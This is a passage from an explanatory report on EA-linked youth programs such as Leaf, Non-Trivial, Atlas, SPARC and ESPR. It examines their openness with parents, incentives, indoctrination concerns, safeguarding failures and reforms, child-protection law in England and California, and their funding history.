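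The page families read before applying should include any fact that might change a reasonable parent's mind. For a course on AI, an organizer could write: "We run this course because we think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and we hope some students will choose to work on preventing one. You don't need to agree with us to take part or do well." The organizer could then name the main funders and link to the latest report to them. Some families would decide not to apply, and the statement matters most for them.

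### Newsletter sign-ups on application forms

Leaf and Non-Trivial ask applicants whether they want newsletters from other organizations. In 2026, the two programs told supporters that this had led to more than 15,000 subscriptions to newsletters from six "high impact organizations". About 7,000 came from a single application round. Leaf lists the partners for that round as 80,000 Hours, Clearer Thinking, Giving What We Can, the Center for AI Safety, High-Impact Medicine and Rational Animations. Clearer Thinking makes tools for better reasoning, and Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity.

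Leaf valued those 7,000 subscriptions at $32,000 to $75,000, or about $4.60 to $10.70 each. At the same rate, 15,000 subscriptions would be worth $69,000 to $161,000 to the organizations that received them. Parents paid $104,000 in tuition for Leaf's winter and summer courses combined, so the email addresses of teenagers, most of whom never got a place, may be worth as much to these organizations as the fees are to Leaf. Leaf doesn't report receiving any payment from the partners.

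Students choose whether to sign up for the 80,000 Hours newsletter, and they can unsubscribe. For a curious student whom Leaf rejects, a good newsletter may be the most useful thing to come out of the application. But because the question is on the application form, an applicant who wants to seem altruistic has an obvious reason to sign up, even if the people reading the applications never look at the answer.

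Organizers can fix this by asking after sending out decisions. If the question has to stay on the form, they should leave every box unticked, describe each organization in a sentence, and state that the answer has no effect on admission. Under British law, children aged 13 and over can consent to online services using their data, so a program may not need a parent's permission. It can still tell parents which organizations will write to their child.

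Non-Trivial and Leaf invite other organizations to contact them when recruiting. They report making more than 1,500 targeted referrals of alumni in 2026 and keeping a database that covers the paths of more than 500 of them. Alumni looking for internships will probably be grateful for the referrals, but families should also know before the course begins that the program plans to follow its students for years and recommend them to employers.

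### Stipends and prestige

Atlas offered $50,000 to each selected student, and Non-Trivial offers scholarships of up to $10,000. Money helps to attract applicants. Harris's paid advertisements for a Leaf history course did poorly, partly for technical reasons, but Harris knew that Atlas and Non-Trivial had done much better with theirs. In *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*, Harris suspected that a financial incentive greatly increases the effect of advertisements, "at least for this age group".

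Persuading a teenager to apply is different from changing what the teenager believes. Atlas had applicants analyze an essay on AI risk. *Atlas Fellowship*, an EA Forum post, questioned the size of the program's scholarship. One fellow, whom Atlas later hired as a junior counselor, defended it in the comments, arguing that the prize gave applicants a reason to understand the essay properly and build a thoughtful counterargument. Fellows could also have the money before the camp began, so they were free to ignore the curriculum. If the graders did reward good counterarguments, this was a fair way to use a large prize, because students could win it by disagreeing.

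But some families can't easily turn down $50,000. Another fellow in the same discussion described an Atlas poll that 50 to 60 fellows answered. Only seven said their parents were already paying for everything, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. The fellow who described the poll had a place at Cambridge but might not be able to afford it. The money gives a student like that more freedom, but it also means that parents who dislike a program's purpose may feel they have no right to refuse.

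Generosity can also attract students who only pretend to agree. *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*, a former student's article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, describes Leaf's 2022 residential program. Leaf spent more than £2,000 per participant, with restaurant meals every night, bowling and escape rooms. The writer feared that many of the "zealous new co-converts" were more interested in essay prizes and free trips to European capitals than in doing good. The writer was guessing at other people's motives, but the more an organizer spends on students who seem committed, the harder it is to tell which of them are sincere.

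Leaf has since stopped running residential programs and now charges families who can pay, so the article doesn't describe its current courses well.

Paying for travel, or replacing wages from a summer job, lets poorer students take part and is hard to object to. Prizes need more care. An organizer can open them to any topic, as Non-Trivial does for its main awards, and include judges who don't share the organization's views. A prize for the best criticism of the course would show students that they can win by disagreeing.

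Offering prestige costs a program less than offering money, and it may appeal more to parents. Non-Trivial tells parents that 30% of Oxford's Ellison Scholars are its alumni. A parent could read that, donate, and still think of the program as preparation for university.

### Deference to impressive adults

The teenagers these programs select are often good at working out what adults want to hear, as Hurford warned. They may also be at an age when they want someone to tell them what to do. *The road you might want to take* is a post by a young member of EA who found the movement while struggling with what to do after school and quickly made it part of their identity. The post warns of a "passive prescriptivism" in programs for under-18s, in which students absorb a whole worldview even though nobody gives them orders. The writer would have preferred to hear that worldview described as one that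 some people hold, and thought discussions of AI safety had made the problem worse.

Fewer of Leaf's winter 2026 students arrived set on one degree, and Leaf thinks this probably made them "more receptive" to changing their plans. Undecided students have the most to gain from new information, but they are also the easiest to push.

Leaf's 2022 program is a good test of how far teenagers defer to adults, because the adults turned out to be wrong. According to Cherwell, they showed students promotional videos that presented Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, as "nothing short of a saint". The students found his plan of getting rich in order to give the money away "blindingly shortsighted". Some also did not accept that extinction risks should come before poverty and climate change, though the writer remembers discussions heading that way. So bright 17-year-olds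 can resist a poor argument from adults they admire, although students who had no doubts would have been less likely to write an article about the program.

Former participants quoted in the student press disagree about how much pressure there was. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 feature in the University of Pennsylvania's 34th Street Magazine, quotes three of them, including Evan Osgood and a fellow the magazine calls Alice. Osgood heard alignment researchers speak at the Atlas camp, was convinced, and now researches the security of language models. Alice left Atlas wanting little more to do with EA after several men there challenged her views on feminism, one of them during the last-night party.

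The third, Samuel Ratnam, felt that Non-Trivial's worksheets "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and recalled trying to persuade others about AI safety when he returned as a facilitator. He now does alignment research and doesn't appear to regret what happened, so he would count as a success in a survey of alumni. Non-Trivial and Leaf report that no one complained of harm tied to ideology in the feedback forms or in an anonymous form for Research Foundations in 2026. This suggests that few students felt pushed and minded it, but students who were pushed and came to agree would have had little reason to complain.

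One reply, made by a commenter under Shlegeris's post, is that teenagers always pick up values from somewhere, so EA might as well offer its own. Another commenter answered that most teenagers never experience strong, deliberate influence of this kind. A third thought EA's values were more "totalizing" than the usual alternatives. That commenter had attended ESPR at 17 and called it "an incredibly positive experience", but still felt uneasy about outreach to people that young. This unease seems to me to describe the risk correctly, but it applies far more to ten days in a country house than to a weekly video call.

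### When teaching becomes indoctrination

Philosophers of education disagree about what makes teaching indoctrination, and their accounts ask different things of these programs.

Ivan Snook's *Indoctrination and Education* (1972) argues that a teacher indoctrinates by intending students to believe something regardless of the evidence. Most organizers would pass this test, since they think the evidence supports their view and want students to look at it. A funder can check by asking what an organizer would do if half of a cohort studied the arguments carefully and concluded that AI risk was overblown. An organizer who would rewrite the lessons until fewer students reached that conclusion would probably fail Snook's test.

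Michael Hand's *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018) counts students as indoctrinated if they come to hold a belief for some reason other than evidence and argument, such as admiration for a teacher, even if the belief is true. This is a harder test for a camp, because students who stay up until midnight with brilliant new friends may adopt those friends' opinions. Staff can't prevent that, but they can invite respected people who disagree with each other.

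Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argued in 2009 that the harm of indoctrination is closed-mindedness, in which students become so attached to a belief that they can't take objections seriously. An organizer can look for this by asking alumni, some months after the program, what would change their minds.

All of these accounts let a teacher treat some claims as settled. Robert Dearden argued in 1981 that teachers should present a question as controversial when people can hold opposing answers without being unreasonable. Specification gaming happens in real AI systems, so a course can teach it as fact. Whether AI is likely to wipe out humanity this century is controversial by Dearden's standard, because well-informed experts disagree. The organizers' own view belongs in the lesson too, as long as students know whose view it is.

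Some early teaching material blurred this line. Non-Trivial's first online course, in 2022, included a question about which of two people saves more lives. A commenter on the launch post chose one and got the response "not quite". The commenter thought the question had no clear answer, and that marking one wrong would make students accept an authority's view. Another commenter worried that compulsory quizzes send the message "these people know better; I'm here to be judged". A high school student praised the site for "subtly teaching EA principles", but a parent might prefer that it teach them openly. Non-Trivial soon replaced this course with the Fellowship, and has since added criticism of EA to its curriculum.

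Leaf says an earlier, free version of its AI course included a lesson called "AI risks aren't (just) science fiction". The title gives students the conclusion before the evidence. The same lesson could be called "Are AI risks science fiction?" without changing its content.

### The right to an open future

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Young children can't yet use some of the rights adults have, such as choosing a religion or a career, so other people have to hold these rights in trust for them. Those people can violate the rights before the child grows up by making the later choice impossible. One of his examples was Amish families who took their children out of school after eighth grade, which left the children prepared for little besides Amish life.

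A five-week course does nothing comparable, and may even give students more options. Students told Leaf that they had discovered careers in AI safety, biosecurity, policy and animal welfare that they hadn't known existed. One winner of Non-Trivial's Fellowship had been interested in cybersecurity and finance but afterwards planned to work on AI safety "or whatever's high impact while still being fun", according to a comment on Non-Trivial's job advertisement. That student could still go back to cybersecurity. Non-Trivial's students also choose their own research topics.

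The danger comes from decisions that are hard to reverse. Harris lowered Leaf's minimum age to 15 so that British students could take part while choosing their A-levels, the two years of specialized study that determine which degrees they can apply for. Advice to keep mathematics can help them at that point, because it leaves them able to move into economics or computer science later, as Todd pointed out, and students who drop it will struggle to do that. Other advice could harm them. One commenter hoped to steer students away from medicine on the grounds that an extra doctor has a small effect, but a 17-year-old who gives up a place at medical school for that reason may find it very hard to get another.

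Identifying with the cause can also narrow a student's options. Shlegeris worried that students would stop doing mathematics for fun, and a commenter responded by suggesting that the curriculum teach the value of other activities. Organizers could also ask students not to make pledges, drop subjects or leave school because of anything they learned in the past few months.

Feinberg's standard can demand too much if it means keeping every option open. Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that this is impossible, and that children also gain from committing deeply to something. A teenager who trains for the mathematics olympiad or the national swimming team gives up a lot, and most people admire it. These programs should allow the same kind of commitment, but students need an easy way out, with their friends, grades and a plausible degree still in place.

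### Religious camps, party youth wings and cadets

Many organizations recruit teenagers to a cause, and society accepts most of them. A religious summer camp usually tries harder to shape children's beliefs than any program in this field, but parents can tell what it is from its name and often send their children because they share the faith. Good News Clubs, which teach evangelical Christianity after school to American children as young as five, ask for a parent's written permission. Young people who join Young Labour or the Young Conservatives know which party they will be helping and can easily find its rivals.

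Military cadet forces are the closest comparison. The British government funds its cadet forces, presents them as youth organizations and doesn't require cadets to enlist, although many later do. Critics call this disguised recruitment. Even so, anyone who joins the Army Cadets knows that the army is involved. Cadets who want to enlist before they turn 18 need a parent's consent, and they have a right to leave while they are still minors.

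A family can learn almost nothing about the cause from names like Leaf, PAIR and Non-Trivial, so these programs need to explain more than a church or a political party does. They ask much less of students than the army does, and students can quit at any time, which is an important point in their favor.

English schools have legal duties on political balance that private programs don't. Section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires local authorities, governors and head teachers to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in the teaching of any subject at a state-maintained school. Section 407 requires them to take reasonable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up, including in extracurricular activities organized by the school or on its behalf. Separate regulations put similar duties on academies and independent schools.

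These rules cover a lunchtime club that a school runs with Leaf's materials, but not a sixth-former who applies to Leaf from home. Much of what such a club would teach, such as how neural networks learn, isn't political. Whether governments should pause AI development clearly is, so the school has to make sure students hear both sides. The sides don't need equal time, because in a 2007 case about showing Al Gore's climate film in schools, the High Court took "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate. Private programs could voluntarily adopt that standard with little difficulty.

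### Questions for parents and teachers

These questions work for any program, including general AI camps and commercial ones. A good organizer can answer them in a short email.

1. **Why do you run this program, and what do your funders hope it will achieve?** Ask for the latest public report or appeal to funders, then compare it with the page for applicants.
2. **What would count as success for a student who ends up disagreeing with you?** An organizer who has thought about this will have an example.
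3. **Which readings or speakers reject your main claims?** Ask for names. A lesson in which the staff answer objections doesn't count.
4. **Who receives my child's contact details, and when do you ask for permission?** The answer should cover newsletters, referrals and how long the program keeps track of alumni.
5. **What does a student have to do to receive money or a prize?** Topic and opinion shouldn't affect the result unless the rules are explicit about it.
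6. **What advice do staff give about subjects, degrees and careers?** Ask whether they would tell you if a student under 18 was thinking of leaving school or turning down a university place.
7. **What invitations might follow?** The Cherwell writer was at a conference in Berlin, barely 17, about a month after first hearing of EA. Parents should know in advance who organizes such trips and who pays.
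8. **Can I talk to a former student who didn't stay involved?** Every program can find an enthusiastic alumnus. One that also stays on good terms with students who walked away has probably made it easy for them to do so.

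## Keeping students safe

A program can put students at risk by trusting the wrong adult with them, even if it is open about its cause. This happened at ESPR in 2017, when the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was helping to run the camp. CFAR has since admitted that it did not then see protecting people from dangerous attendees as a core part of its job. Safeguarding, the rules and practices that protect minors from abuse and other harm by adults or peers, depended mostly on whether individual staff noticed problems and spoke up.

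### ESPR in 2017

In a 2019 account of its mistakes, CFAR describes letting a man who had been coming to its events since 2015 assist at the camp. Some staff were his friends. Many staff found him manipulative or dismissive of ordinary ethics. They had kept him out of several other events, but CFAR had no consistent policy on whom to exclude. Nobody looked up his past writing online, which might have revealed that several other communities had thrown him out.

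He wanted a student, who was a minor, to leave camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He persuaded a CFAR staff member to ask the camp director for permission, and he invited the student. CFAR doesn't report what the director answered. Several other staff members stepped in to prevent the trip, but by then the student had decided not to go. The student doesn't feel harmed, and CFAR believes no students were harmed.

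CFAR did not invite him to any more youth programs, but he could still attend its other events. In January 2018 one of his former partners reported abuse to the panel of one CFAR employee and two outside volunteers that controlled access to those events. In April the panel advised against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The panel had left the allegations out of its report because of privacy concerns. That September, three public posts accused him of abuse, and CFAR found the accusations credible. It then told the ESPR students and their parents, more than a year after the camp.

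CFAR says it failed by spending little time vetting volunteers and guests, and by undervaluing procedures that still work when someone is manipulating the people who follow them. CFAR has since made it easier for staff to veto an invitation or record a concern. The table lists measures that could have helped at each step.

| Step | What went wrong | What would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|
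| Choosing staff | Many people had doubts, but nobody had to act on them | References from earlier communities, an online search and a veto for every staff member |
| Asking permission | A colleague requested an exception for him | A written ban on private trips with students that even the director can't waive |
| Inviting the student | The student had to decide how to respond to an adult from the camp | Telling students on the first day that staff may not invite them anywhere, and whom to tell if one does |
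| Responding | CFAR excluded him only from youth programs | Sending him home, telling the student's parents and suspending him from all events |
| Handling the later complaint | The leaders made a decision without seeing the allegations | An experienced outside investigator who gives the decision-makers the allegations in confidence |

A criminal record check might not have helped, since CFAR's account mentions no conviction. Checking references and searching online would have taken little effort and been more likely to work. The ban on private trips is the best second defense because it would have protected the student even if the vetting had failed.

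One critic of outreach to teenagers considered the episode a strong reason not to expand such outreach until organizers could show that they had learned from what happened. ESPR moved to a new director and legal entity in 2019, so parents can't judge how the camp works now from CFAR's reforms. PAIR, ESPR's sister camp, says in its FAQ for parents that some of its staff have certificates in first aid and crisis intervention, and it invites parents to raise concerns. The FAQ doesn't mention vetting, a safeguarding lead or a complaints procedure. The camps may well have all three, and publishing the details would address the critic's concern better than general assurances would.

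### Background checks in England and California

No single law governs camps and clubs for children in England, and nobody routinely inspects them. The UK government's *Using after-school clubs, tuition and community activities* therefore tells parents what to ask for. Every provider should have policies on child protection, staff suitability, and health and safety, and should name a designated safeguarding lead to deal with concerns. The government also offers providers free online training that takes about an hour (UK government, *Out-of-school settings*, 2020). The rules may become stricter. In May 2025 the government asked for evidence on safeguarding in these settings, the education minister Josh MacAlister told Parliament (MacAlister (2026), in *Children*).

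The law on volunteers has already changed. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) issues criminal record certificates in England and keeps a list of people who may not work with children. People on this list may not do "regulated activity", which until recently did not include volunteering under supervision. The UK government's *Regulated activity* (2026), written for schools, explains that this exemption ended on September 1, 2026. Supervised work now counts as regulated activity if a volunteer does it on more than three days in any 30, or overnight. *The end of the supervision exemption* (2026), by the law firm Keoghs, points out that the change applies to organizations working with children across England.

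Camps and online courses can now get the highest level of check for these volunteers. The check is optional, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but knowingly using a barred person is a crime. An organizer who skips the check has no reliable way to find out who is barred. A British check may also reveal little about an instructor who has always lived abroad. The commercial summer school Oxford Royale gets an international equivalent for such staff, and a camp with instructors from several countries should do the same.

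American rules vary by state. In California, where SPARC takes place, the Legislature's *AB506* requires staff and regular volunteers at youth service organizations to complete training on child abuse and undergo a background check. A regular volunteer is an adult who spends more than 16 hours a month or 32 hours a year with children, according to *AB 506*, a summary by the law firm Folger Levin. Businesses that provide services to minors must also tell parents their background check policy in writing.

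The two thresholds give different results for the people who typically help with these programs. The table assumes that the organization falls under each law and that online teaching counts the same as in-person teaching.

| Volunteer | Over the English threshold? | Over the California threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Counselor living at a ten-day camp | Yes, from the first night | Yes, within two or three days |
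| Mentor leading a one-hour call each week for five weeks | Yes, with five days in 29 | No, with five hours in total |
| Speaker visiting for one evening | No | No |

The mentor may have more private contact with students than anyone else in the program, so an American organizer should run a background check anyway. Visiting speakers don't need one if staff stay with them the whole time. Safeguarding rules should cover funders as well. The *Young Person Safeguarding Policy* (2024) of the Sutton Trust, a British education charity, has a code of conduct that covers donors and trustees as well as staff.

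A general AI camp on a university campus can rely on its host for much of what keeps students safe. The University of Maryland requires all camp staff to have current first aid and CPR certificates, and those in regular contact with children to have documented training in reporting abuse. A camp in a rented country house has to write its own rules and find someone to enforce them.

### Two adults and a way to report

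California also requires youth organizations to have at least two mandated reporters present "to the greatest extent possible" whenever staff are with children, according to the state legislature's *AB2669*. Mandated reporters are people legally required to report suspected abuse. In England, government guidance for parents lists unsupervised one-to-one contact without a parent's consent as a warning sign.

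These rules conflict with what students value most about the camps. SPARC schedules one-on-one conversations with staff, and ESPR's day ends with mathematics at midnight. Organizers can keep these activities and still follow the rules by having mentors and students talk on a bench within sight of other people, and by assigning two staff members to late activities. The rules probably matter more at midnight than during morning classes, because fewer people are around to notice a problem.

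Staff and students also need to know whom to tell about concerns. In England, a parent or colleague can take an allegation about someone who works with children to the local authority designated officer, an official at the local council. California's rules require policies for reporting suspected abuse to someone outside the organization. CFAR's panel, by contrast, reported to CFAR's own leaders.

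A legal duty to report child sexual abuse should take effect in England in May 2027, according to *Updates to reporting sexual abuse and DBS checks* (2026) from CPSU, a child protection unit for sport. Anyone in regulated activity, including volunteers who sleep at a camp, will have to tell the police or local authority if they witness sexual abuse or if a child or perpetrator tells them about it. One report per incident is enough, so a counselor can go to the safeguarding lead as long as the lead passes the report on. CPSU describes failing to report as a crime, but the government says it chose not to attach a criminal penalty. People who fail to report could instead lose the right to work with children. Anyone who tries to stop a report could go to prison for up to seven years.

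This duty would not have covered the Burning Man invitation, because nobody had disclosed or witnessed sexual abuse. A camp therefore needs its own rule that staff report any breach of the code of conduct, even a small one by a popular colleague, because several minor reports about one person may be the only warning an organizer gets.

### Students aged 14 to 21

ESPR, PAIR, Leaf and Non-Trivial all accept both minors and adults. English guidance treats everyone under 18 as a child. Staff checks don't cover adult participants, so a 21-year-old may join a program with children without having been checked.

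The difference in age matters most at night. PAIR's house has around 20 bedrooms for about 42 people, so most presumably share rooms. Oxford Royale separates students by gender and age. The Summer Science Program is a long-running American research program. Its *Health & Safety* describes double rooms separated by gender, key cards, and four teaching assistants and residential mentors who live in the building. PAIR's wider age range makes separation by age essential, and an organizer who can't house minors and adults separately should narrow the range.

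Programs also need a written rule on relationships. The age of consent in England is 16. Adults who regularly teach or coach under-18s in sport or religion commit an offense if they have a sexual relationship with them, but the government's guidance describes no such offense for academic camps. An organizer should forbid these relationships for all staff, including a 19-year-old counselor who was a student the year before, and between adult and minor participants. The rule for staff should still apply after the program ends, because an adult's influence over a former student may be just as strong.

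Adult participants can also help keep younger ones safe. A 20-year-old at PAIR, for example, will see things at dinner that staff miss. The University of Cambridge's *What support is available*, a page for its online learners, makes every adult participant responsible for responding if they think a child may be at risk.

### Private messages and Discord servers

Online programs don't have to supervise sleeping arrangements, but they have much less control over who talks to whom. The Future Leaders Network's *Digital Safeguarding Policy* divides the risks into conduct (such as bullying), content (such as unsuitable or unreliable material) and contact (which includes grooming and other cases where online and offline life meet). A mentor who suggests meeting a student at a conference creates a contact risk much like the one at ESPR, but without colleagues nearby who could step in.

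Non-Trivial's students talk on Discord, a chat service where moderators can read shared channels but not the private messages members send each other. One small tutoring provider, A-Level Exam Mastery, forbids facilitators to message students privately outside monitored channels. It also records every live session and keeps the recordings for at least 90 days. Other programs could easily copy the ban on private messages. Recording may make students less willing to argue about a subject as contentious as AI risk, so a reasonable alternative would be to have a second staff member drop in on calls unannounced.

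Facilitators also need a rule for other platforms. The Wildlife Trusts (2023), a group of British nature charities, tell staff never to accept friend requests from young people. This will feel unnatural to a 19-year-old mentor whose student is 18 and about to start at the same university. The mentor can wait to accept a request until the course is over and the student is an adult.

Rules for staff don't stop participants from messaging each other. An organizer can show students how to block private messages from strangers on the server and name two people they can send a screenshot to. Alumni need a separate server. Leaf and Non-Trivial have online alumni communities with many hundreds of members, and as those members grow up, a shared server would give more and more adults a way to contact new 14-year-olds.

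### When the subject itself is distressing

Some students may find the ideas in these programs harder to cope with than the people. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR and SPARC, describes what happened to people who came to believe that AI might soon transform or end the world. Salamon had talked with a few hundred of them over 12 years. Some agonized over buying a hot chocolate because the money could have gone to something important. Others could no longer enjoy a day at the beach with friends, lost interest in learning mathematics for its own sake, or wondered whether honesty still mattered when so much was at stake. Some decided to let a stranger at an AI safety organization judge what they should do with their lives.

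Salamon compares starting to take AI risk seriously to losing a childhood religion. People who stop believing in God may doubt for a while that it is worth getting out of bed or caring about their friends. Both are still worthwhile, but people who learned to justify them through faith need time to find other reasons. Salamon guesses that taking AI risk seriously is often even more disruptive.

She partly blames the workshops. People have habits that protect them from strange ideas and rash decisions, such as trusting a feeling of disgust or doing something because it is their job. CFAR's classes sometimes weakened these habits while trying to teach clearer thinking. This matters for physical safety too, because CFAR's staff believe the man at ESPR tried to make them ignore their gut reactions to him. A camp that teaches teenagers to question such reactions should also tell them that they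 can walk away from an adult who makes them uncomfortable without giving a reason.

Salamon's evidence is a set of impressions, mostly from people who had sought out CFAR or the AI safety community, so it can't show how often teenagers react this way. Leaf found some anecdotal evidence that its 2022 residential program had overwhelmed students. By contrast, one team that taught existential risk in schools reported in 2019 that its lessons had probably reassured students more than disturbed them, since a large proportion of the students thought human extinction much more likely than experts did.

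That conclusion is plausible for some students, but the team inferred it from the students' estimates and didn't measure how they felt. A teenager can write down a 50% chance of extinction without distress, then become frightened when an admired researcher explains a 10% chance in detail. The setting also matters, because students go home to their families after a classroom lesson, while at a camp they may discuss the end of the world until after midnight with people they met that week. An organizer can find out which students are worried by asking them, before and after the lesson, how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much the thought bothers them.

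Salamon found that talking with someone who had been through the same thing helped people, as did hearing why hobbies and honesty still matter when the stakes are high. Organizers can easily provide both, for example by asking an alignment researcher to talk about their life outside work. They can also schedule the hardest material in the morning and leave time afterwards for something unrelated. But Salamon knew of at least one person who felt ready to think about the subject after CFAR's help and later decided that this had been a mistake, so students should be able to skip sessions.

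Some students will need more support than a conversation. After admitting a student, the Summer Science Program requires parents to disclose their child's past and present mental health problems, when doing so can no longer affect admission. It warns that long hours and intense work can worsen conditions normally under control at home. Days at ESPR are also long, so protecting students' sleep may do as much good as changing the curriculum.

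The American Camp Association asks camps to plan how they would get a camper to a mental health professional. Its staff also answer a 24-hour crisis line for any American camp, including non-members, according to its *2021 Hotline Review Lessons Learned*. An online program with students in 30 countries can't rely on one country's services. It needs each student's address and a parent's phone number before the first session, and facilitators have to know who will use this information in an emergency.

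### What a clean record is worth

Non-Trivial describes the safety record of its 2026 Research Foundations Program as excellent. Its forms produced no complaints about ideology, the content, or relationships between people. Non-Trivial asked about all three and offered an anonymous form, which is better than what most programs publicly report doing.

The strength of this result depends on how many harmed students would have reported the harm. The table shows the chance of receiving no reports, assuming each harmed student decides independently whether to report. The reporting rates are invented for illustration.

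| Students harmed | No reports, if 10% would report | No reports, if 50% would report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 1.5% | Almost 0% |

Because 417 students finished the program, the absence of reported harm is good evidence that it harmed fewer than one in ten of them, but only weak evidence that it harmed nobody. The 115 accepted students who didn't finish are the most likely to have had a bad experience, and they may never have seen the final form.

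Serious abuse is also the harm least likely to show up on a form. Many victims feel ashamed or try to forget, and very few sue within three years of turning 18, which is why the UK government is abolishing that time limit for their compensation claims. Parents also can't infer much about a summer camp from a four-week online course, because adults at a camp have far more access to students.

The Summer Science Program reports that most health and safety concerns in more than fifty years have been minor, such as sunburn and sports injuries, but parents will also want to know about the others. A more useful report would list how many students were asked, how many answered, every type of concern they raised and what the organizer did about it. It would include students who dropped out, and the organizer would ask everyone again a year later. A program that reports three minor concerns and explains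 how it handled them gives parents better evidence than one that reports none, because it shows that students speak up and that someone responds.

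## Paying for the program

Vetting staff, housing minors apart from adults and keeping two adults at every late activity cost money, but most risk-focused programs charge families nothing. For about a decade, a few donors who wanted more people working on existential risk covered most of the costs. The largest donor then decided to withdraw, and the programs that survived did so by cutting costs, finding a different kind of donor or asking parents to contribute.

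### Early grants to the camps

SPARC was cheap at first because its founders worked almost for free. In early 2016, only one of its five main organizers, Anna Salamon, was paid for working on it, according to Open Philanthropy. The camp cost about $90,000 in 2015. That year the Future of Life Institute awarded it a three-year grant of about $30,000 a year, about a third of that budget.

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy granted the SPARC summer camp $304,000 over two years. The first year's share, $137,000, was more than the camp had cost the summer before. It paid for alumni events, travel, unexpected costs and half of a logistics manager's salary. It also let SPARC save the low tens of thousands of dollars it expected from companies each year, which gave the camp its first reserve. Without the grant, Jacob Steinhardt would have had to spend more time asking companies for money, and might not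 have raised enough.

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that the new manager would work for CFAR, because it had doubts about CFAR's management. CFAR's failure to vet a volunteer at ESPR the following year suggests that those doubts were reasonable. A funder with similar doubts could make part of a grant conditional on fixing the problem.

Open Philanthropy's grants to SPARC kept growing, with a renewal of $560,000 over two years and then, in 2022, another $700,000 over two years. The 2022 grant provided $350,000 a year, more than twice the $100,000 to $150,000 that SPARC now gives as its annual cost, so it probably paid for much besides the camp.

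Open Philanthropy's funding for European camps also grew. It paid $120,000 for the eight-day pilot, then $340,000 for two years of ESPR. Once the team was running several camps a year, it received $1,436,000 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC General Support*.

### The rise and closure of the Atlas Fellowship

The Atlas Fellowship was by far the most expensive program in the field. In March 2022, Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million for a summer program and scholarships. The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave another $5 million, according to the EA Forum's page on the *Atlas Fellowship*.

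Most of this money was for students to spend. Atlas planned about 100 scholarships of $50,000, others of $12,000 for students in India, $1,000 for each of 500 finalists, and a $1 million fund for projects. Together these came to about $6.7 million, excluding instructors, lodging and flights. In 2022, Atlas ran four 11-day camps in Berkeley and one in Britain for a total of 106 students, according to Impala's nonprofit profile *Atlas Fellowship Inc*. The camps ranged in size from eight to 31 students.

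FTX went bankrupt that November, which ended the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy gave Atlas another $1.8 million in December and $2 million in April 2023, the date given in Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship — General Support (2023)*. Open Philanthropy's three grants totaled $8.8 million, bringing the total from both donors to $13.8 million.

For its second year, the Atlas Fellowship cut the scholarship to $10,000 and kept the 11-day camp free. The core classes covered reasoning, markets, agency, mathematical modeling and integrity. Risk from advanced AI was an elective, alongside machine learning, climate change and math puzzles. Students could therefore skip the class on AI risk, although the donors had funded the camp to reduce catastrophic risks and worried about AI most.

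In November 2023, Atlas announced that it was closing. It gave three reasons: the funding landscape had changed, the programs had achieved less than it expected, and some of its staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

Losing the Future Fund made a third year harder to pay for, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Open Philanthropy had given Atlas $2 million only seven months earlier. The admission about results is more informative, because an organization seeking a grant has a strong incentive not to make it.

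Atlas's scholarships made its costs rise with every student it admitted. At the upper end of SPARC's current costs, $50,000 would pay for ten places at a camp. Some fellows needed the money for university, but SPARC and ESPR attract olympiad medalists without paying students to come. An organizer who wants to offer scholarships should start with small ones and increase them only if strong applicants decline for lack of money.

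### What happened when Good Ventures left

Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, decided to stop funding a handful of "sub-causes". It said it had added new areas so quickly that its leaders were "stretched" too thin to engage with them all. The cuts came to less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures didn't name the sub-causes in its announcement, but Non-Trivial told its supporters that high school programs were among them.

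The cut was small for Good Ventures, but it removed the main source of income for several grantees. Good Ventures made the decision without Open Philanthropy's staff and said it was not a judgment on the grantees' work. Non-Trivial's lead grantmaker at Open Philanthropy estimated that the program met Open Philanthropy's standard for cost-effectiveness and wrote, "I would like to see them get funded." Good results therefore do little to protect a program that relies on a single donor.

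Each of the three programs in the table received an "exit grant", a final payment to keep it running while it looked for other funding (Open Philanthropy, *SPARC — General Support*, 2024; Open Philanthropy, *FABRIC General Support 2024*, 2024; Good Ventures, *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant*, 2025).

| Program | Exit grant | Awarded | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | $180,000 | August 2024 | At least one summer at current costs |
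| FABRIC | $582,000 | 2024 | About one year, by the funder's estimate |
| Non-Trivial | $916,374 | April 2025 | Two years |

Before its exit grant arrived, Non-Trivial had a funding gap of about $360,000 for 2025 and $1 million for 2026. It drew up a minimal plan with 500 students in its first stage and 50 Fellows, compared with 800 and 150 in its normal plan. It also warned that it could lose staff if it didn't learn early whether it would have the money.

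The EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to EA community projects, gave Non-Trivial about $394,000 in October 2024 to teach 100 more students, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers*. If Non-Trivial's appeal hadn't already counted this grant, it and the exit grant together covered all but about $50,000 of the gap. The 2026 Fellowship had 137 Fellows, close to its normal size.

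Leaf had more trouble raising money. It was still using an EA Infrastructure Fund grant from early 2023, which had lasted because online courses cost less than the program Leaf had raised the money for. After its 2024 courses, Leaf appealed for £70,000 (about $90,000) and warned that its future was uncertain. One funder had already rejected it without giving a reason. Leaf raised nothing on the crowdfunding site Manifund. Its only new income in the previous year had been £16,616 from students' parents, and its reserves would cover one more summer.

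### A new main donor

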